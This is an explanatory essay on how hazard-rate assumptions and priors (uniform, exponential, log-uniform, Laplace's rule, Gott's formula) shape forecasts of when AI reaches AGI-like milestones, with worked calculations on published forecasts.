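# How Hazard-Rate Assumptions Shape Forecasts of AI Milestones

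## How a forecast of a date implies a chance for each year

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Forecasters have made timelines by polling researchers, pooling predictions on public websites, extrapolating the growth of computing power, and looking at how long other ambitious technologies took. Most spread their probability over many possible years instead of giving only a single year. For example, they may give one probability that the milestone is reached by 2030 and a higher one that it is reached by 2050. They usually leave some probability for the next century or for the milestone never being reached.

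A spread of this kind is a probability distribution over arrival dates. It implies a chance that the milestone arrives in any given year if it has not arrived before, which statisticians call the hazard rate. The term comes from the study of deaths and breakdowns, but here the event is the arrival of an AI milestone. The distribution and the yearly hazard rates contain the same information, but the hazard rates are easier to argue about. A forecast of "50% by 2045" is hard to assess by itself. It may rest on a belief that the yearly chance is constant, that it rises while companies put more computing power into training, or that it falls as failures pile up, and evidence can count for or against these beliefs.

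### From dates to yearly chances

Write F(t) for the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t. This is the cumulative probability, the figure people quote when they give "30% by 2035". The survival probability, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the chance that the milestone has still not arrived. The density f(t) measures how fast F is rising at time t; over a whole year it comes to roughly the probability that falls in that year. The hazard rate is the density divided by the survival probability:

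h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a milestone arrives by the start of 2030 and a 28% chance that it arrives by the start of 2031. The forecast implies an 8% chance that it arrives during 2030. The hazard rate for 2030 is the chance that it arrives that year if it hasn't arrived before. There is an 80% chance that it hasn't, so the hazard rate is 8/80 = 10%.

Multiplying the yearly chances of non-arrival converts hazard rates back into a cumulative probability. Three years at a hazard rate of 10% leave a survival probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the cumulative probability is 27.1%, not the 30% that adding the rates would give. In continuous time, the survival probability is S(t) = exp(−∫h), where h is the hazard rate and the integral runs from 0 to t. A continuous rate differs slightly from a yearly chance, since a rate of 0.105 per year gives a yearly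 chance of 10%. The percentages below are yearly chances.

Most forecasters publish two or three points rather than a full curve, so the calculation gives only an average yearly chance for each period between points. For example, a forecast might give 10% by year 10 and 50% by year 30. Over the first decade, survival falls from 1 to 0.9. If p is the yearly chance, (1 − p)^10 = 0.9, so p is about 1.05%. Over the next twenty years, survival falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so (1 − p)^20 = 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and p is about 2.9%. The forecast therefore implies that the average yearly chance nearly triples after year 10.

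The two points determine only the average hazard rate in each period. The curve S(t) = exp(−0.1054 × (t/10)^1.715) also passes through both points, but its hazard rate rises smoothly, from about 0.35% at year 1 to 1.8% at year 10 and 4.0% at year 30. Choosing between the step and the smooth climb requires some view about what drives progress.

### Updating on non-arrival

Time passes and the milestone does not come. If a forecaster has learned nothing else, the chance of arrival within t more years, given none by time T, is

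1 − S(T + t) / S(T)

In the example, a forecaster who reaches year 10 without an arrival should lower the chance of arrival by year 30 from 50% to 44% (1 − 0.5/0.9). The chance of arrival in the next ten years is nonetheless higher than it was at the outset, about 25% (ten years at 2.9%) instead of 10%, because the forecast always gave the first decade a lower yearly chance than the years that follow. If the yearly chance stays at 2.9%, the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, moves from year 30 to between year 33 and year 34. The wait until the median is then under 24 years, down from 30 at the outset.

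Time passing without the milestone arriving can, on its own, move a forecaster's median date later but never earlier, so a median that moves earlier must reflect other evidence.

A falling hazard rate need not mean that anything in the world is slowing down. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two theories, one in which the yearly chance of arrival stays at 20% and one in which it stays at 2%. The hazard rate today is the average, 11%. The chance of ten years without arrival is about 11% under the first theory (0.8^10) and 82% under the second. If those ten years pass without arrival, the forecaster should put only about 12% on the first theory, which lowers the hazard rate to about 4%.

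### A forecast from early 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, publishes full probability distributions, so his forecasts suit this exercise. In January 2026 he forecast when AI would equal or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. His median was December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) divided this distribution by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The other columns are calculated from these percentages.

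| Period | Probability | Not yet arrived at the start | Chance given no earlier arrival | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% | 10.4% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 72% | 35/72 = 49% | 15.3% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 37% | 13/37 = 35% | 10.3% |
| Later | 24% | 24% | | |

The hazard rate rises and then falls. The last column gives yearly rates because the current term had only about three years left when Kokotajlo made the forecast. The term starting in 2033 has a higher chance than the current one, 35% against 28%, but the yearly rates are about the same. After 2037 the rate drops further. Ord puts about a tenth of the probability more than 25 years out, and a yearly chance of only 6% is enough to reduce the chance that the milestone is still to come from 24% to 10% over some fourteen years.

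An author at the AI Futures Project, replying to a reader about a related coding milestone, partly attributed the long tail to slower growth in computing power and human research labour in later years. Uncertainty about which theory is right, as in the 20% and 2% example, would have the same effect on the curve.

The curve is highest in 2028, and Ord reads off a 27% chance of arrival by that point. The hazard rate does not peak at the same time. The average probability per year falls from about 9.3 points in the current term (28/3) to about 8.8 in the next (35/4), while the hazard rate rises from 10% to 15%. With a constant hazard rate, the most likely single year is always the one about to begin.

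A median alone does not determine the chance for each year. An invented second forecaster could also have a median at the end of 2030 but think the chance is the same every year. That chance must be 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or 12.9%. The four periods then get 34%, 28%, 16% and 22%, which is not very different from Kokotajlo's figures. But if January 2033 comes without such an AI, the invented forecaster's median is again five years away, in early 2038. Kokotajlo's median moves to around 2041, when the survival probability on his curve falls to 18.5%, half its January 2033 value of 37%.

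If the only new evidence in 2026 had been that the milestone had not arrived, Kokotajlo's median would have moved about eight months later. Instead, in April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI systems were completing longer coding tasks sooner than the group had expected. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Spread over the remaining fourteen months, this is a yearly chance of between 31% and 60%, compared with about 10% on the January curve. The largest single cause of the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to.

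### Forecasts that share a median

Two published forecasts show the same thing. In a review of older timelines, the research group Epoch AI compared the 2022 prediction of users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, with that of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on the subject. The median was 2039 for Metaculus and 2040 for Cotra. The yearly chances in this table are calculated from the cumulative ones, counting eight years from 2022 to 2030.

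| Forecast | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | Yearly chance to 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | 29%, 63%, 83% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Cotra | 15%, 60%, 97% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 5.0% |

The hazard rate falls throughout in the forecast of the website's users and rises throughout in Cotra's. Epoch AI interpolated where a forecaster had given no figure, so the decimals are not very reliable, but the trends are too large for rounding to reverse. If the milestone had not arrived by 2050, the two forecasts would imply quite different chances for the following year.

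Small cuts to cumulative probabilities can also imply proportionally larger cuts to the yearly chances. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. Brendan Halstead of the project thought the forecast overconfident, partly because of unknown factors outside the model, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Most of his scepticism concerns the years after 2030, if the milestone has not arrived by then. His figures cut the yearly chance in the five years after 2030 by a third, from about 20% to 13%, and the yearly chance before 2030 by a fifth, from 30% to 24%.

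The most likely year, or mode, is no safer as a summary than the median, and readers easily confuse the two. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses humans in 2027, which was their most likely year. Their medians were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. When the AI Futures Project published new forecasts around the end of 2025, it complained that several newspapers had overstated the delay by comparing the old mode with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

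### Which event the date refers to

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI and the Metaculus users AGI, so even that comparison is rougher than it looks. Epoch AI attached the same caution to its whole review. The terms in most frequent use are these:

- AGI, with no agreed test for when it has arrived. The AI Futures Project uses the word for its own "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", the milestone in Kokotajlo's curve, which is a higher bar than matching an ordinary human.
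- Transformative AI, which changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ord's version is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.
- Automated Coder, which concerns software engineering at AI companies and nothing else.
- Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI.

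One person's forecast dates for different milestones can be a year or more apart. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, while his charts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* showed a 50% chance of expert-level AI by about July 2029. If these dates were attributed to two different people, a reader could mistake them for a disagreement.

Forecasters disagree about the gap between milestones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, holds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon build an AI that beats experts at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually reject this step. They expect a shortage of data from fields outside AI research to hold progress back, and METR's findings at Anthropic do not address that question. As an illustration, if the chance of a Superhuman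 AI Researcher next year is 50%, and expert-level AI follows within the same year in 80% of those cases, the hazard rate for expert-level AI is 40%. If it follows in only 20% of those cases, the hazard rate is 10%. New evidence about the automation of research raises the 50% but does not change the 80% or the 20%. Tadepalli's objection seems right, but it gives no reason to prefer 20% to 80%.

Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some of its authors had been assuming that nobody would. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project settled on forecasting what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. To turn this into a forecast that allows for slowdowns, a reader has to estimate the probability of a slowdown. If the chance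 of arrival in a given year is 30% with unhindered progress, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strict enough to rule arrival out, the hazard rate for that year is 0.75 × 30%, or 22.5%.

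## Uniform, exponential and log-uniform priors on one example

Kokotajlo's curve draws on detailed evidence about current AI systems. A forecaster without such evidence can start from a simple rule for spreading probability over time, which determines how the yearly chance of a milestone changes the longer it goes without happening. Three common rules, applied to the same question, give chances for the next decade that differ by a factor of two. Changing one of their inputs changes these chances much more.

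The question needs a starting date, and the usual one for AI research is 1956, the year of a workshop at Dartmouth College. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, also counts from 1956. Its definition of AGI includes the requirement that the AI cost no more than a human doing the same tasks. If no such AI exists at the end of 2026, 70 years after the starting date, what is the chance that it arrives in the next 10 years, and in the next 30?

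The earlier updating rule, 1 − S(T + t)/S(T), applies to every prior. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) explains that the rule is simple because learning that something has lasted T years rules out all shorter durations and scales up the probabilities of the longer ones by the same factor, so that they total 100%.

### The three formulas

A uniform prior gives each year the same probability between the start and an end point B years later. The survival probability is the share of the range still ahead, S(t) = (B − t)/B. Dividing S(T + t) by S(T) cancels the B underneath, which leaves

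chance = t / (B − T)

With an end point of 150 years (the end of 2106), 80 years remain, so the chance is 10/80 = 12.5% for the next ten years and 30/80 = 37.5% for the next thirty.

An exponential prior has no end point. Its hazard rate is a known constant, r, so S(t) = exp(−rt). In the ratio of the two survival probabilities T cancels:

chance = 1 − exp(−rt)

An exponential prior with the same median as the uniform prior, 75 years, allows a fair comparison. Its hazard rate is r = ln 2 / 75, or about 0.0092 a year, and the chance that the milestone arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/75). That chance is 8.8% for ten years and 24.2% for thirty.

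A log-uniform prior gives each doubling of the waiting time the same probability. Any wait can be halved for ever without reaching zero, so the prior needs a lower end A as well as an upper end B. The cumulative probability is F(t) = ln(t/A)/ln(B/A), and the survival probability is S(t) = ln(B/t)/ln(B/A). In the ratio, ln(B/A) cancels:

chance = ln((T + t)/T) / ln(B/T)

If B is 150 years, the chance within ten years is ln(80/70)/ln(150/70) = 17.5%, and the chance within thirty years is ln(100/70)/ln(150/70) = 46.8%.

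The last two columns repeat the calculation with an end point of 1,000 years, and with an exponential prior whose median is 500.

| Prior | Next 10 years | Next 30 years | Next 10 years, end point 1,000 | Next 30 years, end point 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 12.5% | 37.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Exponential, same median as the uniform | 8.8% | 24.2% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Log-uniform | 17.5% | 46.8% | 5.0% | 13.4% |

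The log-uniform prior gives the highest chances, although with a lower end of one year it placed 85% of its probability on arrival before the end of 2026. Once those years are ruled out, it still gives more probability to near years than to distant ones, falling from about 1.9 percentage points for 2027 to 0.9 for 2106, while the uniform prior gives 1.25 to every year. The exponential prior gives the lowest chances because 48% of its remaining probability lies after 2106.

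The lower end, A, does not appear in the final formula. A forecaster who set it at one day would have given a 93% chance of arrival by the end of 2026, and one who set it at ten years would have given 72%. Both now give 17.5% for the next decade. The result depends instead on the upper end. Moving it from 150 to 1,000 years divides the ten-year chance by 3.5 under the log-uniform prior and by nearly 12 under the uniform one. Even at a million years, the log-uniform prior still gives 1.4% for the next decade, while the uniform prior gives 0.001%.

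Part of the gap between the two priors comes from their different medians. After 70 years without arrival, the median is 40 years ahead under the uniform prior and only 32 or 33 under the log-uniform. Moving the log-uniform end point to 173 years makes the medians match, and the ten-year chance is then 14.8% under the log-uniform prior and 12.5% under the uniform. The remaining difference is due to skew. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen stressed the same property in a related prior, the Pareto distribution, which they applied to the time until people can tell how much further away AGI is. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, they concluded that such a prior calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a normal distribution with the same median.

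### How the hazard rates move

These are the yearly chances under each prior, with an end point of 150 years.

| Year | Uniform | Exponential | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| 2012 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 2027 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 2057 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 2097 | 10.0% | 0.9% | 10.3% |

Under the uniform prior the hazard rate is 1/(B − t), which rises slowly at first and then steeply. It reaches 100% in the last year before the end point, because the prior assigns no probability to later dates.

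Under the log-uniform prior, the hazard rate is 1/(t × ln(B/t)). As t grows, the factor t lowers the rate and ln(B/t) raises it. The rate is lowest where t × ln(B/t) is largest. The derivative of that product, ln(B/t) − 1, is zero at t = B/e, about 37% of the way to the end point. With an end point of 150 years, the rate is lowest in year 55, around 2012. With an end point of 1,000 years, it is lowest in year 368, in the 2320s. Today, 70 years after 1956, the yearly chance is therefore rising if the end point is less than about 190 years (70 × e) after 1956, and still falling if it is later.

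The exponential prior's yearly chance never changes, which matters less over short periods. A forecaster who held the uniform prior's 1.25% for 2027 constant would get 11.8% over ten years instead of the exact 12.5%. Over thirty years, the same shortcut gives 31% instead of 37.5%.

Davidson argues that a constant rate and a uniform prior give similar forecasts if both assign the same chance to the first year. He estimates the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, given none by 2020. When the first year's chance is 1 in 1,000, he gets 1.59% for the constant rate and 1.60% for the uniform prior. When it is 1 in 100, he gets 15% and 16%. But the 16% is sixteen years at one percentage point each, without dividing by the probability that AGI has not arrived by 2020. A uniform prior of 1% a year from 1956 reaches 100% in 2056, so that probability is 36%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/36, or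 44%. At 1 in 300, the rate he favours, the same correction raises the uniform prior's figure from 5.3% to 6.8%. His argument holds only when the uniform prior covers a long period, because over a short one the approaching end date drives the hazard rate up.

### What "equal ignorance" leaves open

The argument for a uniform prior is that a forecaster who has no reason to prefer one year to another should treat them alike. But the forecast depends on which quantity the forecaster treats as uniform, so two forecasters who both believe they have assumed nothing can disagree. Suppose the wait for AGI is between 10 and 150 years. The first forecaster puts a uniform prior on the wait and gets a median of 80 years. The second puts a uniform prior on speed, the fraction of the distance to AGI that researchers cover in a year, which lies between 1/150 and 1/10. The median speed is 0.053, which means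 a median wait of just under 19 years.

A log-uniform prior avoids this conflict. Its median is about 39 years whether the forecaster works with waiting time or speed, since the logarithm of one is the negative of the logarithm of the other. Caves presents a more general argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If a person's knowledge would be the same after multiplying every duration by some constant, the probability density must be proportional to 1/T, which is the log-uniform prior. Someone who cannot tell whether months, years or decades are the natural unit should give equal probability to waits of one to two months, one to two years and one to two decades.

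The log-uniform prior suits a forecaster who knows of no natural time scale. Caves shows what happens when one is known, using a rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott that is also scale-free and closely related to Laplace's rule of succession. Applied to a woman at her fiftieth birthday party, the rule gives her a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The known time scales for AGI are weaker, because there is no record of how long other civilisations took to build it. But a log-uniform prior needs an end point, B, which is itself a time scale. Without one, ln(B/T) is infinite and the probability of AGI arriving in any finite period is zero.

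The log-uniform prior also depends on the starting date, unlike the other two. With the end date fixed at 2106, the uniform prior gives 12.5% for the next decade whatever the starting date, because only the 80 years ahead count. The exponential prior gives 8.8% regardless. Under the log-uniform prior, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the ten-year chance from 17.5% to ln(36/26)/ln(106/26), or about 23%. A forecaster who uses this prior therefore has to justify a starting date. There is a case for 2000, since Davidson uses it as a rough date for when enough computation to match a human brain became affordable.

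Davidson's own work left him distrustful of priors whose appeal is their simplicity or symmetry, and he recommends looking at comparable technologies instead. The example supports him, at least for a uniform prior over calendar years, because applying the same principle of indifference to speed, over the same range of waits, gives a median wait less than a quarter as long.

### When a constant rate is reasonable

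A constant hazard rate is right for processes without memory. Caves's example is an excited atom with a decay constant of 1/20 per minute. If the atom is still excited after 15 minutes, its chance of decaying in the next minute is the same as it was at the start. This works because physicists know the rate from other evidence and nothing inside the atom builds up towards the decay.

AI research meets neither condition. Researchers build on earlier results, buy more computing power and hire more colleagues, all of which should change the yearly chance of success. Nobody knows the rate, either. Davidson thinks 1 in 300 is a reasonable chance for a year of AI research before any evidence comes in, but would not be after 10,000 years of failure. At that rate, 10,000 failures in a row have a probability of about three in a thousand trillion, yet a forecaster with an exponential prior would still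 say 1 in 300 after seeing them. If instead the rate is constant but unknown, as in Laplace's rule, a longer wait so far implies a longer wait ahead. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows this in general terms.

The exponential prior is still useful as a benchmark. Its forecast does not depend on T, so comparing it with another prior's forecast shows how much the other depends on the 70 years of waiting or on an end date. The exponential prior is also defensible over a few years for someone who has estimated the current yearly chance by other means.

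### What could justify an end date

A uniform prior's end date is a claim that AGI will almost certainly exist by then. Davidson advises using a uniform prior only if there is a reason for that claim, since an arbitrary end date gives an arbitrary yearly chance. Some events have deadlines, such as his example of the next British general election, but AGI has none in calendar years. Computing power offers better candidates for an endpoint, and Davidson considers a log-uniform distribution that ends at the amount of computation evolution used to produce human brains. Turning that amount into a date requires a forecast of how fast computing power will grow.

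The steep rise in the hazard rate near the end is also hard to accept. Davidson rejects normal distributions because, after 500 years of failure, they would make a forecaster ever more confident of success in the next year. A uniform prior does the same as its deadline approaches, and so does a log-uniform prior near the end of its range.

A forecaster who finds 2106 plausible but not certain can reserve some probability for later years or for AGI never arriving. Reserving 20% at the start lowers the uniform prior's ten-year chance from 12.5% to 8.5%. The 8.5% is the 5.3% prior probability of arrival in those ten years (0.8 × 10/150) divided by the 62.7% probability that AGI has not arrived before them (0.2 + 0.8 × 80/150).

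For the log-uniform prior, the effect is larger, and the result now depends on the lower end. With the lower end at one year, the ten-year chance falls from 17.5% to 6.6%, below the uniform prior's figure. With the lower end at ten years, it falls to 9.3%. The log-uniform part gave a high probability to arrival before 2026, so 70 years without arrival count heavily against it. In the one-year case, the 20% that the forecaster held back has grown to 62%. The lower end therefore has no effect only if the forecaster is sure of the upper end. Few people are, so the 17.5% in the comparison is best read as the result of a strong assumption about 2106.

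### A forecast with a log-uniform shape

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) published a distribution close to log-uniform, averaged over eight of its members. Their event was a system that passes an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it apart from a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. The average was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. A commenter noticed that the chances lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the years since 2022, and fitted

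chance = log₁₀(year − 2022)/2 − 0.15

The line gives 30%, 57% and 80%, so its largest error is six percentage points, in 2050. It rises from 0% two years after 2022 to 100% after 200 years, so it is a log-uniform prior on the time since 2022, running from 2024 to about 2222. Each doubling of that time adds 15 percentage points to the cumulative probability.

In the group's average forecast, the yearly chance falls from about 5.2% before 2030 to 3.1% between 2030 and 2050 and 1.3% between 2050 and 2100. Averaging forecasts that disagree can produce a fall by itself, as the example of the two theories with 20% and 2% showed. But the yearly chance also falls from each period to the next in seven of the eight individual forecasts. The exception gave a 93% chance by 2100, and its yearly chance fell from 4.2% to 2.8% and then rose to 3.5%.

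These forecasters started their clock at the present. On the fitted line, the chance of arrival in the ten years after 2026, given none before, is ln(15/5)/ln(200/5), or 30%. With the same end date but a clock starting in 1956, it is 10%. Samotsvety mentions time spent with the latest AI systems, new investment in them and the chance of a war over Taiwan, and did not derive this shape from a principle of indifference. Some members still gave substantial weight to Laplace's rule and to Davidson's priors, which lower the chances. The line also makes arrival certain by 2222, but two of the eight forecasters put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 80 to 90%, because some other catastrophe might come first.

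No uniform, exponential or log-uniform prior can reproduce the rise and fall in the yearly chance on Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve. A log-uniform line through the first two points of Ord's breakdown would reach 100% in about 2043, so it could not match the curve's long tail.

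## Laplace's rule applied to AI research since 1956

An exponential prior needs a known yearly chance, and nobody knows the yearly chance of AGI. Laplace's rule of succession first treats every possible chance as equally likely, then updates on the record of failures. Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He took 5,000 years of history, which is 1,826,213 days, according to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026). His rule gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun will not rise the next day.

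### Deriving the rule

Suppose each calendar year of AI research is a trial with the same unknown chance, p, of producing AGI. Laplace used a uniform prior over p, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The rule follows in four steps.

1. For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n.
2. The average of that probability over all values of p is ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).
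3. By Bayes' theorem, the density of p after n failures is (1 − p)^n divided by 1/(n + 1), which is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n.
4. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under this density, (n + 1)∫p(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2).

The average in step 2 also gives the chance of t more failures after n failures. That chance is 1/(n + t + 1) divided by 1/(n + 1), which equals (n + 1)/(n + t + 1).

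The rule is easy to remember if you imagine two observations before the research began, one success and one failure. After n real failures, the only success among the n + 2 observations is the imaginary one, called a virtual success.

The model assumes that p is constant, but the hazard rate falls with every failure because failures are evidence that p is low. Before the first trial, the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that p is above 5%. A chance that high would probably have produced AGI within a few decades. After 64 failures, the probability that p is above 5% is 0.95^65, or 3.6%. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example with two theories, except that p can take any value between 0 and 1.

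### Davidson's calculation

Davidson counted 64 failures between the Dartmouth workshop and the end of 2020. The rule then gives AGI a chance of 1/66, about 1.5%, in 2021. The chance of no AGI in the sixteen years to the end of 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

which leaves a 20% chance that it arrives by then. (The product in Davidson's report runs on to 81/82, one factor too many, but the answer still rounds to about 20%.)

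The forecast depends heavily on the starting date. In Davidson's sensitivity analysis, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 43% if failures are counted from 2000 and 7% if they are counted from 1800, around the industrial revolution. An earlier start lowers the probability because it adds failures, which are the only evidence in the calculation.

### Two faults

Davidson does not accept the 20%, partly because he finds the rule far too optimistic about the early years. Starting with no failures, it gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year and a 1 − 1/11, or 91%, chance within the first ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecaster in 1956 could have known that.

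This optimism also inflates the forecast for later years. The calculation includes no reason for doubt except the run of failures, so a forecaster who had other reasons for doubt in 1956 should end up with a lower chance after the same 64 failures. Davidson instead sets a much lower first-trial probability, based on comparable technologies. Switching to the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" prior, does not help much. It gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, but still implies a 50% chance in the first year and 82% in the first ten.

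Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule suggests that it will stand for about another month, but everyone knew before it was built that most buildings last far longer. He thinks the rule is roughly right for things that have already lasted much longer than anyone expected, because the time elapsed then outweighs the original expectations. Seventy years without AGI would meet that condition for someone who expected it within a decade, but not for someone who expected it to take centuries.

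Davidson's other objection is that the forecast depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first ten years (five trials) is 5/6, or 83%. With monthly trials, it is 120/121, or 99%. The last column of this table shows the results of the same formula at the end of 2026.

| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance in 2027–2036, after 70 years without it |
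|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99.2% | 12.5% |

Choosing a trial length amounts to choosing a prior. A uniform prior over the monthly chance of success makes an early success much more likely than a uniform prior over the yearly chance. After 70 years of failures, that difference has almost disappeared, so trial length matters little for a forecast made in 2026. The assumed chance of success in the first year still matters a great deal.

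### The time-invariant version

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) removed the rule's dependence on trial length. In their example, two seismologists have recorded no earthquakes in a region for ten years and want to know the chance of another ten years without one. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because their priors gave a decade without earthquakes different probabilities, 1/2 for the first seismologist and 1/11 for the second.

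Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a continuous rate, λ, the expected number of arrivals per year. They look for a prior over λ that stays the same when the unit of time changes, for example from years to months. If a change of unit multiplies every rate by c, the density f must satisfy c × f(cλ) = f(λ) for every c. This is true only if f(λ) is proportional to 1/λ, so the prior is log-uniform.

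The chance of no arrival in T years at rate λ is exp(−λT). After T years without an arrival, a 1/λ prior gives a density for λ proportional to (1/λ) × exp(−λT). The area under this curve near λ = 0 is infinite, so no constant can make it total 100%. Taken literally, the density puts all the probability on rates close to zero, which makes the chance of an arrival in any future period zero. A log-uniform prior over dates with no end date has the same problem.

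Sevilla and Erdil solve this by adding one virtual success. The likelihood of an arrival is proportional to λ, so adding one multiplies the density by λ and cancels the 1/λ. With the right constant, the density is T × exp(−λT). The chance of no arrival in t more years is the average of exp(−λt) under this density:

∫ T × exp(−λT) × exp(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t) = 1/(1 + t/T)

At the end of 2026, T is 70 years. The chance of no AGI in the next ten years is 70/80, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 12.5%. That chance rises to 30% by the end of 2056 and 50% by the end of 2096. The uniform prior also gave a ten-year chance of 12.5%, but the match is a coincidence.

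Two other methods give the same formula. The first applies Laplace's rule after dividing the 70 years into ever shorter trials, which is why the last column of the table approaches 12.5%. The second uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory that gives more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program can express. In this simplified form, the prior probability that the first success comes after k failures is proportional to 1/k².

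The virtual success affects the answer much more than the scale-invariant prior does. It cancels the 1/λ and leaves a flat prior over the rate, which makes very low rates unlikely. With half a virtual success, the rule would still not depend on the unit of time, but the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 1 − (70/80)^0.5, or 6.5%. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their rule is a poor guide when there are still few observations and good reason to expect a long wait. They also warn against using it when the forecast period is much longer than the observed one. In that case it is even more optimistic than Laplace's rule with yearly trials, since the chance of success in the first ten years approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

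### Gott's formula and the Pareto tail

The time-invariant rule gives the same answer as a formula that Gott published in 1993. He held that something that has lasted T years will last at least t more years with probability 1/(1 + t/T). Gott reasoned that an observer has no special place in time, and is therefore equally likely to come across a thing at any point in its life. This gives a 95% probability that the remaining time is between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times it. If AI research has not produced AGI by the end of 2026, that range is 1.8 to 2,730 years.

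Caves shows that Gott's argument works only if the age is unknown. In a large random sample of dogs, about half are in the first half of their lives, but a dog known to be 14 does not have an even chance of reaching 28. Once the age is known, the forecast depends entirely on the prior, and Gott's formula follows only if the density of total durations is proportional to 1/T². A flat prior over the rate implies this density, because integrating λ × exp(−λT) over all rates gives 1/T². Gott's formula and the time-invariant rule therefore rest on the same assumption.

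In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that the dog would not live to twice its age. He gave Gott odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Another of his examples is closer to the case of AGI because it concerns the wait for a success. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for a century, and Gott's formula gave them an even chance of waiting at least another 99 years. If each of the 30 clubs had an equal chance every year, the probability of waiting that long would be 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016. A team's players and owners change well within a century, so the Cubs' failures in the 1920s were weak evidence about their chances in 2008. The failure to build AGI in the 1960s, when computers and research budgets were far smaller, may be similarly weak evidence about the chance of AGI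 in 2027.

A survival probability of T/(T + t) means the waiting time follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail. At the end of 2026, the median wait for AGI is 70 years and the mean is infinite. The rule gives a 6.5% chance (70/1,070) that AGI is still more than 1,000 years away.

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) used Laplace's rule as one argument for a Pareto distribution. It gave a 20% chance that it would take another 40 to 90 years before people can tell how far away AGI is. The time-invariant rule gives the same answer with T = 57, since 57/97 − 57/147 is 20%. The AI Futures Project already tries to estimate how far away AGI is. If its estimates are any good, the event this prior forecasts has already happened.

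### What the rule missed between 2020 and 2026

Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, the chance of AGI in the following year under Laplace's rule fell from 1/66 to 1/72, or from 1.5% to 1.4%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 fell from 20% to 12%. The median date moved from 2085 to 2097, because with yearly trials each additional year without AGI moves the median two years later.

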